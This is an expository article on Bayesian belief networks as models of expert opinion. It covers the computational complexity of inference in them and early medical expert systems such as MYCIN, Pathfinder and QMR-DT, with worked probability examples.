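# Bayesian belief networks as models of expert opinion, and the computational complexity of inference in them

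## What a belief network is and what it means for inference to be hard

A Bayesian belief network is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities, together with a table of probabilities for each node. The graph and tables determine a probability for every combination of values the quantities could take, so a computer can use them to work out, for example, how likely a disease is given some symptoms. In the 1980s, researchers in decision analysis and artificial intelligence used these networks to build expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's judgement, and often got the probabilities by asking the specialist. They also found that computing answers from a large network could take too long to be practical. Chavez and Cooper (1990), in *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks*, called the problem "difficult and almost certainly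 intractable". They included "almost" because the argument depends on P ≠ NP, a conjecture that nobody has proved.

Belief networks have several names. Suermondt and Cooper (1990), in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, list others including "causal networks", "Bayesian nets" and "probabilistic influence diagrams". The usual name is now "Bayesian network".

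### The graph and the tables

A variable is a set of values, such as yes and no or low, normal and high, of which exactly one holds. An arc from one variable to another makes the first a parent of the second. Arcs may not form a cycle, so we can always number the variables with parents before their children.

Most of the content of the graph lies in the arcs that are missing. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who already knows the third, learning one of them does not change the probability of the other. With the variables numbered as above, the graph amounts to the claim that each variable depends on its predecessors only through its parents:

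$$\Pr(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) = \Pr(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

The product rule of probability, which holds for any distribution whatever, breaks the probability of a full combination of values into the factors on the left. Putting the right-hand side in their place gives the formula that defines a belief network:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

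Each factor is one entry in a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of a variable's values for every combination of its parents' values. Any set of tables defines a valid joint distribution if the entries lie between 0 and 1 and the probabilities of a variable's values add up to 1 for each combination. This is convenient because someone who instead assigns probabilities to assorted combinations of events can easily produce a set that no distribution satisfies.

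Suppose an engineer looks after a machine whose bearing sometimes wears out. The engineer's belief network has four yes/no variables: the bearing is worn (F), the machine vibrates strongly (V), it runs hot (H), and it shuts itself down (S). The engineer thinks that wear causes vibration and heat, and that either can trip the shutdown, so the arcs run from F to V, from F to H, and from V and H to S.

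| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| F, worn bearing | none | 0.1 |
| V, vibration | F | 0.8 if worn, 0.1 if not |
| H, heat | F | 0.7 if worn, 0.2 if not |
| S, shutdown | V, H | 0.95 with both, 0.6 with vibration only, 0.5 with heat only, 0.01 with neither |

That makes nine numbers, since the probability of each "no" follows by subtraction. Without the graph, the engineer would face 16 combinations of four yes/no variables and would have to supply 15 numbers, since the last follows from the rest. The graph requires fewer numbers because it is built on the claims that vibration and heat are independent for someone who knows the state of the bearing, and that wear affects the shutdown only through vibration and heat. Either claim could be false. If a worn bearing could also trip the shutdown through a metal detector in the oil, for example, the graph would need an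 arc from F to S, the table for S would double to eight entries, and the total would rise to 13.

The count also depends on the order in which the engineer considers the variables. Suppose the engineer starts with the shutdown and then adds wear, vibration and heat, each time drawing arcs from the earlier variables that still matter. Each new variable then depends on all the earlier ones. Heat, for instance, depends on the other three, because a shutdown without vibration points to heat. The tables now need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 numbers, which removes the saving, although the engineer's opinions are the same. In *Heckerthoughts*, a memoir and tutorial by one of the people who built the early medical networks, Heckerman (2023) shows the same effect in a small network for detecting credit-card fraud, and points out that finding the best order might require searching all $n!$ orders. Heckerman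 avoids this search by ignoring order and drawing arcs from causes to their immediate effects. People find causes easy to name, and a graph drawn this way almost always satisfies the product formula.

### Whose probabilities they are

In the networks that AI researchers built in the 1980s, a number like the 0.8 in the table was a degree of belief, a measure of how confident one particular person was, given everything that person knew. The mathematics works equally well if the number is a frequency, such as the share of worn bearings that vibrate.

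Degrees of belief can be measured, at least roughly. Heckerman describes a technique that uses an imaginary wheel of fortune with part of its face shaded. The engineer considers a machine with a worn bearing and decides whether it is more likely that the machine vibrates or that the wheel stops in the shaded part. The interviewer enlarges the shaded part if vibration seems more likely and shrinks it if the shaded part seems more likely, until the engineer can no longer choose between the two. The shaded fraction is then the engineer's degree of belief that the machine vibrates. The method suits rare events and new equipment because no machine has to break down for it to work.

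It is less obvious that numbers obtained in this way should obey the rules of probability. The standard argument goes back to the physicist Richard Cox. Its first premise is that a single number expresses a person's confidence in a proposition. The others are that confidence in "x and y" is a function of confidence in y and confidence in x given y, and that confidence in "not x" is a function of confidence in x. If both functions are continuous and monotonic, the numbers must follow the product and sum rules of probability, up to a change of scale. Critics usually reject the first premise, since it is far from clear that a single number captures how unsure a person is.

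Heckerman concedes two practical weaknesses in expressing beliefs as numbers. The first is that hardly anyone can tell a belief of 0.601 from one of 0.599, though in most cases the decision would be the same either way. The second, which seems more serious, is that a recent experience or the wording of the question can push the number away from what the person believes.

[Correction to two sentences above. The last sentence should read: "The other weakness is more serious: a recent experience, or the wording of the question, can push the number away from what the person actually believes." The sentence that opens the paragraph on the wheel of fortune should read: "An interviewer can measure degrees of belief, at least roughly." The section continues from here.]

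A belief network of this kind therefore represents one expert's opinion, in both its arcs and its numbers. A second engineer might put the chance of wear at 0.3, or insist on the arc from F to S, without breaking any rule of probability. The computation only works out what the expert's opinion implies, so it does not correct a mistaken opinion.

### Computing an answer

Inference means computing the probability of a variable of interest given the evidence, which is the observed values of other variables. For example, if the machine has shut down and nobody has checked for vibration or heat, inference gives the probability that the bearing is worn.

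By definition, $\Pr(F \mid S) = \Pr(F, S) / \Pr(S)$. Neither the numerator nor the denominator is in the tables. The product formula gives probabilities only for combinations of all four variables, so the program has to add up the probabilities for every possible combination of vibration and heat.

| Vibration | Heat | Shutdown with a worn bearing | Shutdown with a sound bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
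| yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.05320 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.01710 |
| yes | no | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.01440 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.04320 |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.00700 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08100 |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00006 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.00648 |
| Sum | | 0.07466 | 0.14778 |

Given the shutdown, the probability that the bearing is worn is 0.07466 / (0.07466 + 0.14778), or about 0.336. This is more than three times the probability before the shutdown, but the bearing is still probably sound. As the largest entry in the table shows, sound bearings are common, and machines with sound bearings sometimes run hot for other reasons.

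Unobserved variables make inference laborious because it has to sum over their possible values. If the engineer had found both vibration and heat, there would be nothing to sum over. The table entry for S would cancel from the numerator and denominator, and the probability of wear would be 0.056 / 0.074, about 0.76.

### One cost for the expert and one for the machine

A yes/no variable with $k$ yes/no parents needs $2^k$ numbers. The shutdown has two parents and needs four. With ten parents it would need 1,024, and with twenty more than a million, which no expert will ever supply. (There are shortcuts, such as the noisy-OR, a rule that fills a whole table from one number per cause.)

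With naive summation, the machine's work grows instead with the number of unobserved variables. If there are $n$ of them, all yes/no, the sum has $2^n$ terms for each value of the variable of interest. The two unobserved variables in the table above gave four rows, and thirty would give about a billion.

Before 1985, as Heckerman recalls, critics of probability in AI did not separate the difficulty of assessing probabilities from the difficulty of computing with them. They objected that $N$ yes/no variables have $2^N$ combinations, and that no human could assess that many degrees of belief, or reason about them, once $N$ passed a dozen or so. The graph makes the assessment tedious but possible, since a hundred yes/no variables with at most three parents each need at most 800 numbers. But with one variable observed and one of interest, the naive sum over this network still has $2^{98}$ terms,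 about 3 followed by 29 zeros. A better program can avoid much of this work by using the independences in the graph. How much it can avoid depends on the graph's shape, particularly its treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from a tree.

A network can also be hard to specify but easy to compute with. If a binary variable has twenty binary parents, the expert has to supply about a million probabilities, but once all the parents have been observed, the computer only has to look up one of them. So making a network easier to specify may not make inference easier, and vice versa.

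Complexity theorists separate the difficulty of filling in the probability tables from the difficulty of inference by how they measure the size of a problem. Huggins (2013) notes in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that size in these results means the total size of the tables. A network with a million-entry table is therefore a large input, and an algorithm may take correspondingly longer on it and still count as fast. The hardness theorems are about the work left for the computer once the expert has filled in every table.

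### P, NP and NP-hardness

The naive sum is slow, but someone might find a fast method. To argue that no fast method exists, computer scientists compare the problem with others that no one has found a fast way to solve.

Complexity theorists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Running time here means the worst case, the longest the algorithm takes on any input of a given length. At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps would finish an input of length 100 in a millisecond, while one that takes $2^n$ steps would need about 40 trillion years. P is the class of yes/no problems for which a fast algorithm exists.

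NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can verify a proposed list of 300 names by checking 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

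A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another, such that the answer to the second gives the answer to the first. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B yields one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. So to prove that another problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce SAT to it.

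Gregory Cooper proved that inference in belief networks is NP-hard by showing how to turn any logical formula into a network. Huggins explains that because a network can encode a formula, a program that handled every network quickly would also solve SAT quickly. Turning networks into formulas would not have shown that inference is hard. Inference returns a number rather than a yes or no, so it falls outside NP, and later work placed it with counting problems (the class #P), which theorists believe are harder still.

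### What does not follow

The result would no longer show that inference is hard if P turned out to equal NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons to think P ≠ NP: many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for SAT, and such an algorithm would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. The second reason is stronger, according to the post, but neither is a proof. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that proof does not provide a technique for resolving the original question, which remains open.

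NP-hard does not mean "takes exponential time" either, though papers on belief networks have often treated the two as the same. *A Combination of Exact Algorithms for Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks* (1991) describes Cooper's theorem this way, with a footnote about the lack of a formal proof. A respectable conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, long supported this reading. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables, for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts, and Anthropic (2026) gave another refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The new algorithms are still much too slow to put 3-SAT in P, and they make no practical difference to computing inference in a belief network. In *OpenAI's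 claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer's memory could hold a larger one.

For someone with one network to run, the most important qualification is that Cooper's theorem is about the worst case. It concerns a program that must accept any network and any choice of evidence, and it may not apply to a narrower range of networks. For example, fast exact algorithms exist for networks that have at most one path between any two nodes and a fixed limit on the number of parents per node. The theorem also doesn't establish how common hard networks are among those that experts draw. Fortnow makes the general point that P ≠ NP could be true while practical solvers work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

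NP-hardness describes how running time grows over an infinite family of inputs, so no single network is NP-hard. The engineer's network belongs to the family that Cooper proved hard, but inference in it took eight products and a division. An engineer with a larger network can run inference on it to find out whether it is tractable. The theorem matters more to people who write general-purpose inference software, because unless P = NP they cannot promise that it will be fast on every network a customer might build.

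## How expert systems came to be built as belief networks, 1959 to 1991

Programs that diagnose disease with probabilities are more than twenty years older than the belief networks of AI. Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed the idea in 1959, and over the next decade medical researchers built many such programs, usually on two simplifying assumptions. They assumed that the patient has exactly one of the diseases on the program's list, and that the findings (symptoms, signs and test results) are independent of one another for anyone who knows the disease. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, calls this the simple Bayes model. The probability of disease $d$ given findings $f_1,\dots,f_m$ is then

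$$\Pr(d \mid f_1,\dots,f_m) = \frac{\Pr(d)\prod_j \Pr(f_j \mid d)}{\sum_{d'} \Pr(d')\prod_j \Pr(f_j \mid d')}$$

where the sum runs over all the diseases. As a belief network, the model has a single disease node with an arc to every finding and no other arcs. It is cheap for both the expert and the computer. Ten diseases and twenty yes/no findings need 209 numbers, and an answer takes about two hundred multiplications. If the findings could depend on one another in any way at all, the same list would need more than ten million numbers.

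Several of these programs made more accurate diagnoses than experienced physicians. But they covered small areas of medicine, and in the early 1970s critics argued that the independence assumption would break down as the lists grew. In 1978 Dennis Fryback reported that a simple Bayes program became markedly less accurate as it took in more findings, and traced the decline to findings that were not independent. When findings are dependent, such a program can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a disease has a probability of 0.5, and a finding is nine times as common with the disease as without it. The finding raises the probability of the disease to 0.9. If a second finding always accompanies the first, the program multiplies the odds by nine again and arrives at 0.988, although the second finding adds no information.

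At the time, researchers saw only one alternative within probability theory, a full table covering every combination of diseases and findings, which was unmanageable. Edward Shortliffe, who supervised Heckerman's doctoral work at Stanford, recalls in the foreword to the book that people also dreaded having to revise such a table after collecting the numbers. Most researchers gave up on probability and turned to rules of thumb.

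### Certainty factors

Shortliffe's own rule of thumb was the certainty factor, which he devised for MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections with rules of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis". Each rule carried a number between −1 and 1. A factor of 1 meant the evidence fully confirmed the hypothesis, −1 meant it refuted the hypothesis, and 0 meant it made no difference. The number was supposed to measure how much the evidence changed belief in the hypothesis, whatever that belief had been beforehand. When two rules supported the same hypothesis with factors $x$ and $y$, the program combined them into $x + y - xy$.

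In early 1985 Heckerman was a teaching assistant on one of Shortliffe's courses. While listening to Shortliffe explain the model, he began to suspect that certainty factors were probabilities in disguise. Probability theory already has a measure of how far evidence changes a belief, the likelihood ratio

$$L = \frac{\Pr(e \mid h)}{\Pr(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

It is the number by which evidence $e$ multiplies the odds of hypothesis $h$. It runs from zero to infinity, so Heckerman squeezed it into the range from −1 to 1:

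$$CF = \frac{L-1}{L+1}$$

Evidence that is equally common whether the hypothesis is true or false has $L = 1$ and a factor of 0. Evidence that is nine times as common when the hypothesis is true has $L = 9$ and a factor of 0.8. That factor raises a belief from 0.1 to 0.5, or from 0.5 to 0.9, so a certainty factor of 0.8 is not a probability of 0.8. Two such rules together multiply the odds by 81, which corresponds to a factor of 0.976, while MYCIN's formula gives 0.96. The two methods also nearly agreed for rules in a chain, and the new definition had all the properties the designers of certainty factors had asked for. Over the following year Heckerman proved that any measure with those properties must be a rescaled likelihood ratio.

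The translation exposed an assumption that MYCIN's users had unknowingly made. Multiplying two likelihood ratios is correct if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis and also given its negation. The second condition is hard to satisfy when there are more than two diseases. Suppose the hypothesis is flu and the alternatives are pneumonia and a stomach ulcer. Rusty sputum and pain on breathing might be independent among patients with pneumonia and also among patients with an ulcer. But they are still correlated among all the patients without flu, because either symptom makes pneumonia more likely, and therefore the other symptom too.

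Heckerman therefore writes in the 1991 book that certainty factors can assume more than the simple Bayes model. The later memoir describes their assumptions as less extreme. Both can be right, because MYCIN's rules could form chains, from a sore throat to an inflamed throat to an infection, whereas simple Bayes ties every finding directly to the disease. But where several findings bear directly on one of many diseases, certainty factors need the extra condition.

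### From rules to influence diagrams

According to Heckerman's memoir, belief networks in AI descend partly from certainty factors. In the 1970s Richard Duda and Peter Hart built PROSPECTOR, a program for mineral exploration, on a variant of the certainty-factor model. Hart then met two decision analysts, Ron Howard and Jim Matheson, and the model inspired them to create the influence diagram. Judea Pearl later heard Howard talk about influence diagrams and began to work on networks. This is one participant's recollection, written some forty years later by a former student of Howard's, so it is weak evidence of what motivated Howard or Pearl. The geneticist Sewall Wright had already described the graphs themselves in 1921.

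An influence diagram is a belief network with two more kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice, and the arcs into it come from whatever the decision maker will know when choosing. A value node holds a number for how good or bad each outcome is. A program solves the diagram by finding the choice with the highest expected value.

In the previous section, the engineer's network gave a probability of 0.336 for a worn bearing after a shutdown. If a new bearing costs $1,000 and running the machine on a worn one causes $5,000 in damage, leaving the bearing alone has an expected cost of 0.336 × $5,000, or $1,680, so the engineer should replace it. Before the shutdown, the probability was 0.1 and the expected cost was $500, so leaving it alone was the better choice.

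Decision analysts drew these diagrams for one client at a time. Howard estimated that a patient considering a coronary bypass would have paid about $5,000 for an analysis in 1990. AI researchers hoped to spread that cost by building one diagram for a whole class of decisions. The diagrams also gave them a compromise between simple Bayes and the full table, because an expert could connect only the findings that depend on one another.

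Sceptics replied that in any realistic field almost everything would depend on almost everything else. Heckerman conjectured in response that, because human memory is limited, experts must treat many things as independent to think about their field at all, whether or not those things are independent. If so, a network of an expert's opinion can have few arcs even where the field itself has many dependencies. The conjecture does not show that such a network is accurate. To correct false assumptions of independence, Heckerman proposed revising the model when data contradict it.

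### Pathfinder

The best-documented early attempt to build a large network from one person's judgement is Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph-node diseases from tissue viewed under a microscope. A group at Stanford and the University of Southern California started it in 1983, with the pathologist Bharat Nathwani as the expert. The field covers over 60 diseases and about 100 features that a pathologist can see. A program could help because studies had found that general pathologists disagreed with lymph-node specialists in as many as half of all cases.

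The first version used rules and had no way to express uncertainty. For the second, the team tried simple Bayes and two alternatives to probability, certainty factors and the Dempster–Shafer theory. Simple Bayes gave the most accurate diagnoses. The trial also revealed two faults in Nathwani's probabilities. He had set too many of them to zero, so in over 10 percent of cases an unlikely feature ruled out the correct disease. He had also assessed all the features for one disease before going on to the next, and found that he much preferred to compare one feature across all the diseases. He therefore assessed the whole table again, which produced Pathfinder III, still a simple Bayes model. Heckerman remembers that even with independent features the job required almost ten thousand probabilities, but the table in the 1991 book lists 16,620.

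The independence assumption was plainly false. In some diseases, for example, abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) make it much more likely that the disease has destroyed the channels between them. In 1986 Heckerman and Nathwani tried to draw the missing arcs but failed. Heckerman asked whether, given any disease, seeing one feature would change Nathwani's belief about another. Sometimes Nathwani answered that he had never thought about the two features together. Each feature helped him distinguish diseases within a different small group, and he never confused the two groups.

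Heckerman's solution, the similarity network, requires only comparisons that the expert already makes. He explains it with five causes of a severe sore throat: viral pharyngitis, strep throat, mononucleosis, tonsillar cellulitis and peritonsillar abscess. The expert first draws a similarity graph, in which a line joins two diseases that people are likely to confuse. Every disease must be reachable from every other along the lines, so five diseases need at least four lines.

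Next, for each line, the expert pretends that only its two diseases exist and draws a small belief network of the features that help to tell them apart. The network for strep throat and viral pharyngitis includes pus on the tonsils, with an arc into it from the feature for whether neither, one or both tonsils are involved. The expert leaves out quality of voice because it doesn't help to separate these two diseases, but includes it in the network for cellulitis and abscess.

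The computer then merges the small networks by keeping every node and arc that appears in any of them. If two features never appear in the same small network, the merged network treats them as independent given the disease, which settles the questions that Nathwani could not answer. Heckerman proved that the merged network follows from the expert's statements, provided that the diseases are mutually exclusive, no arc points into the disease node, the merged arcs form no cycle, and no probability is zero. Many of Pathfinder's probabilities were zero, which violated the last condition. Nathwani had to spend more than eight hours checking the merged network by eye, and called the process "quite painful".

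Pathfinder IV, the version with dependent features, needed 74,854 probabilities, and Heckerman cut the total with a second device, the partition. Before giving any probabilities for a feature, the expert sorts the diseases into groups whose members the feature does not help distinguish. For spots on the palate, strep throat and cellulitis form one group and the other three diseases form another, so the expert assesses two distributions instead of five. If the feature has other parents besides the disease, the expert makes a partition for each combination of their values. Making the partitions went quickly because the same groupings recurred from feature to feature.

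Partitions also removed false differences between similar diseases. Nathwani could rarely repeat a probability to more than one significant figure, so when he assessed these diseases separately, he gave each a slightly different number, and the program treated the differences as evidence.

| | Pathfinder III (independent features) | Pathfinder IV (dependent features) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 60 | 63 |
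| Features | 112 | 108 |
| Probabilities the model needs | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert gave | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours spent on the structure | 8 | 43 |
| Hours spent on the probabilities | 35–40 | 39 |
| Average rating by the expert, 0 to 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Average loss per case, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

The last two rows come from a test on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A pathologist who had recently trained with him looked at the slides and entered the features into both programs. Nathwani then rated the two lists of probabilities without knowing which program had produced which, and rated Pathfinder IV's higher. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

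Heckerman also tested whether the difference was worth the extra work. For each case, he took the best diagnosis for the patient under each program's probabilities and calculated how much worse it was than the best diagnosis under Nathwani's own probabilities for the same features. He expressed the loss in micromorts, one-in-a-million chances of death. Nathwani was willing to pay $20 per micromort, which made the better network worth about $6,000 per case, enough to cover the cost of the additional hours after a few patients. This result is much less reliable than the ratings. Pathfinder III's diagnosis matched the one based on Nathwani's probabilities in 47 of the 53 cases, and Pathfinder IV's matched in 50, so the difference comes from a handful of patients. Chance alone would produce a difference as large about 8 percent of the time.

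In both measures, Nathwani judges a model of his own opinion, so they measure how faithfully the network reproduces that opinion, not how often it is correct. Heckerman chose this standard because non-specialists overlook or misread features, and in a separate study that used the true disease as the standard, these errors were large enough to hide any difference between the two programs. A patient's diagnosis could therefore depend more on what the pathologist saw than on which program was used.

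Heckerman reviewed the 12 cases in which Nathwani clearly preferred Pathfinder IV. The new arcs had helped in eight, but the pathologist had observed features that depended on each other in only three of those. In the other five, the arcs had helped earlier, during the interviews. Nathwani gave better probabilities for the colour of a cell when he could first assume what kind of cell it was, because he no longer had to average over the kinds in his head.

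The extra arcs increased computing time. Pathfinder IV usually answered in under a second, but it took almost 20 minutes for some features in its largest cluster of dependent features.

### KNET and ALARM

Other networks followed, and so did software for drawing them. *KNET* (Chavez and Cooper, 2013) describes a program for the Apple Macintosh in which the user draws ellipses for uncertain quantities, squares for decisions and diamonds for values, joins them with arrows, and clicks on a node to fill in its table. (The paper dates from about 1988 but, like several conference papers of this period, carries the year its proceedings went online.) The paper also recommends that each variable pass a "clarity test", meaning that a clairvoyant who knew all the facts could give its value without asking what the question meant.

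REFEREE is a program that represents a biostatistician's judgement about how far to trust a clinical trial. Its first version used certainty factors, and the team found that the same factor was serving both as a degree of belief and as a grade for the trial's quality. The experts and programmers lost track of what the system was supposed to measure, so the team rebuilt it as a belief network in KNET.

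ALARM, which some papers call DxNet, dates from 1989. Ingo Beinlich and colleagues built it from an anaesthesiologist's judgement, to work out what has gone wrong when a patient's monitors give warnings. It has 37 variables, far fewer than Pathfinder, but its graph has many loops, whereas most of Pathfinder's arcs start from a single disease node.

### The noisy-OR

Pathfinder could treat its diseases as mutually exclusive, because two diseases in the same patient usually occupy different lymph nodes or different parts of one. In general medicine, hospital patients often have four or five diseases at once, so each disease needs its own node in the network, and a finding that many diseases can cause needs an enormous probability table. The noisy-OR avoids the need for such a table.

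It rests on a simple picture of causes. Each cause $i$, when present, produces the effect with probability $p_i$, and whether it succeeds has nothing to do with the other causes. The effect is then absent only if every cause that is present has failed:

$$\Pr(\text{no effect} \mid \text{causes}) = \prod_{i \text{ present}} (1-p_i)$$

If each $p_i$ were 1, this would be the logical OR, in which any one cause is enough to produce the effect. The "noise" is the chance that a cause fails to produce it.

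In this form the effect can never occur without one of the listed causes, which is rarely true. The leaky noisy-OR adds a probability $p_0$ that something outside the model produces the effect, and so multiplies the product by $1-p_0$. The leak complicates the interview slightly. An expert can't easily isolate the contribution of one cause from the background, but can say how probable the effect is when cause $i$ is the only one present. Call this answer $q_i$. The effect is then absent only if both the cause and the leak have failed, so $1-q_i = (1-p_0)(1-p_i)$. Solving for $1-p_i$ and substituting gives

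$$\Pr(\text{effect} \mid \text{causes}) = 1-(1-p_0)\prod_{i \text{ present}} \frac{1-q_i}{1-p_0}$$

With $k$ causes the expert supplies $k+1$ numbers in place of $2^k$.

On the engineer's machine, vibration and heat can each cause a shutdown. The engineer put the probability of a shutdown at 0.6 with vibration only, 0.5 with heat only and 0.01 with neither. The noisy-OR formula then sets the fourth entry of the table, the probability with both, at 1 − 0.99 × (0.4/0.99) × (0.5/0.99), or about 0.80. But the engineer had said 0.95. Vibration and heat reinforce each other on this machine, and the noisy-OR cannot represent that. The error has little effect here, since using 0.80 lowers the probability of a worn bearing after a shutdown only from 0.336 to 0.313.

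Heckerman gives a medical example in which the assumption is reasonable. Appendicitis can inflame the lining of the abdomen when irritating substances leak from the appendix, and a ruptured ectopic pregnancy can inflame it through bleeding. To a good approximation, neither process makes the other more or less likely to reach the lining. The assumption would fail if two diseases worked through the same mechanism, because a patient who resisted one would tend to resist the other.

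Heckerman and Shwe (2013), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, also require that causes and effect be yes/no variables and that an effect, once present, stay present whatever other causes occur. A disease that suppresses a fever breaks the second condition, since no choice of $p_i$ lets a cause make its effect less likely.

### Turning Internist-1 into a belief network

The noisy-OR made it possible to convert an existing body of expert judgement into a belief network. Internist-1 and its successor QMR (Quick Medical Reference) were University of Pittsburgh programs for diagnosis in internal medicine, and their contents had taken about 25 person-years of work. They used scores instead of probabilities, as Henrion (2013) explains in *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets*. For each disease and finding, the "frequency", from 1 to 5, records how often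 patients with the disease have the finding, and the "evoking strength", from 0 to 5, records how strongly the finding should bring the disease to mind. Each finding also has an "import", from 1 to 5, which records how important it is to explain the finding.

A group at Stanford and elsewhere turned these scores into a network called QMR-DT, where DT stands for "decision-theoretic". It has two layers, with an arc from each disease to every finding in its profile. The group replaced the frequencies with probabilities they obtained by questioning Randy Miller, one of the main developers of both programs. Shwe and Cooper (2013) list these probabilities in *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation*.

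| Frequency score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding in a patient with this disease and no other | 2.5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 98.5% |

Five answers from one person thus supplied the numbers for more than 40,000 arcs. The imports became leak probabilities. The evoking strengths became unnecessary because inference computes how strongly a finding points to a disease. That computation also requires the prevalence of each disease, which Internist-1 did not record. The group estimated it from about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. QMR-DT therefore combines expert opinion with frequencies counted among people ill enough to be in hospital.

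Papers differ on the size of QMR-DT. Shwe and Cooper used a version from the Internist-1 contents of about 1986, with 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arcs, or about ten possible causes per finding. Its formula has no leak. Henrion's version, called QMR-BN, has 576 diseases and includes leaks, because most findings sometimes turn up as false positives. Heckerman and Shwe round the figures to 600 diseases, 4,000 findings and 40,000 arcs.

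All of these versions keep some simplifications from the old programs. Internist-1 treated age, sex and family history as findings, as though diseases caused them. Henrion's version moves age and sex above the diseases, where they affect how likely each disease is. More seriously, no disease has an arc to another disease. One of Shwe and Cooper's test patients had mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and also high blood pressure in the lungs caused by another disease. Mitral stenosis is a standard cause of that condition. The model gave the stenosis a probability of 0.80, but it gave the resulting high pressure only 0.00066 and the form that arises by itself 0.99. These are estimates from a long simulation, and other errors may have contributed, but a network without arcs between diseases cannot represent one disease leading to another.

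Some of the group wanted to go on from diagnosis to treatment. Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model*, extend QMR-DT to an influence diagram, with treatments as decisions and the patient's preferences as values. In their example, a patient has a 1 percent chance of syphilis. A program that only ranked diseases by probability would probably leave syphilis out, although penicillin does little harm and untreated syphilis does a great deal.

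Heckerman and Shwe used the contents of QMR-DT to compare three ways of combining evidence: simple Bayes, the noisy-OR, and a model equivalent to MYCIN's method of combining certainty factors. All three started from the same probabilities, so any differences in their results came from their independence assumptions. The test used 20 difficult cases from the *American Journal of Medicine* in which pathologists had established the patients' diseases at autopsy. It was a harder test than Pathfinder's because the correct diagnoses did not depend on the expert behind the model.

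The noisy-OR came closest to the true diagnoses overall. Simple Bayes set the probabilities too low because it makes them add up to 1 across all the diseases. The MYCIN-style model set them too high because it considers each disease separately, so the same finding can count fully toward any number of them. In the first case, the noisy-OR gave five diseases a probability above one half, and simple Bayes gave none. The MYCIN-style model put 43 of the noisy-OR's 50 highest-ranked diseases above one half.

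The noisy-OR was still often wrong. In three of the 20 cases it ranked the true disease 74th, 116th and 212th. The other two models took less than a second per patient, but the noisy-OR took up to three hours and still gave only an estimate, because the authors knew of no practical way to compute its exact answer for patients with so many findings.

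## Exact inference algorithms and their cost, 1982 to 1990

The two best-known exact methods from the 1980s for avoiding the naive sum are Judea Pearl's message passing, which needs an extension for networks with loops, and Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter's clique tree.

### Messages in a network without loops

Pearl's *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982) described message passing for trees, in which every variable has at most one parent. Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (1983) extended it to singly connected networks, in which a variable may have several parents but at most one path connects any two variables.

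Cutting an arc of such a network leaves two pieces with no other connection, so the evidence divides into two parts as well. For an arc from B to A, let $e^+$ be the evidence on B's side and $e^-$ the evidence on A's side. Two messages cross the arc, each with one number for every value $b$ of B:

$$\pi(b) = \Pr(b \mid e^+), \qquad \lambda(b) = \Pr(e^- \mid b)$$

The π message goes from the parent B to the child A and contains B's probabilities given only the evidence on B's side. The λ message goes from A to B and contains the probability of the evidence on A's side for each value of B. By Bayes' rule, B's probabilities given all the evidence are proportional to $\pi(b)\lambda(b)$. To compute a message leaving a variable, the program uses that variable's table and the messages that arrived along its other arcs.

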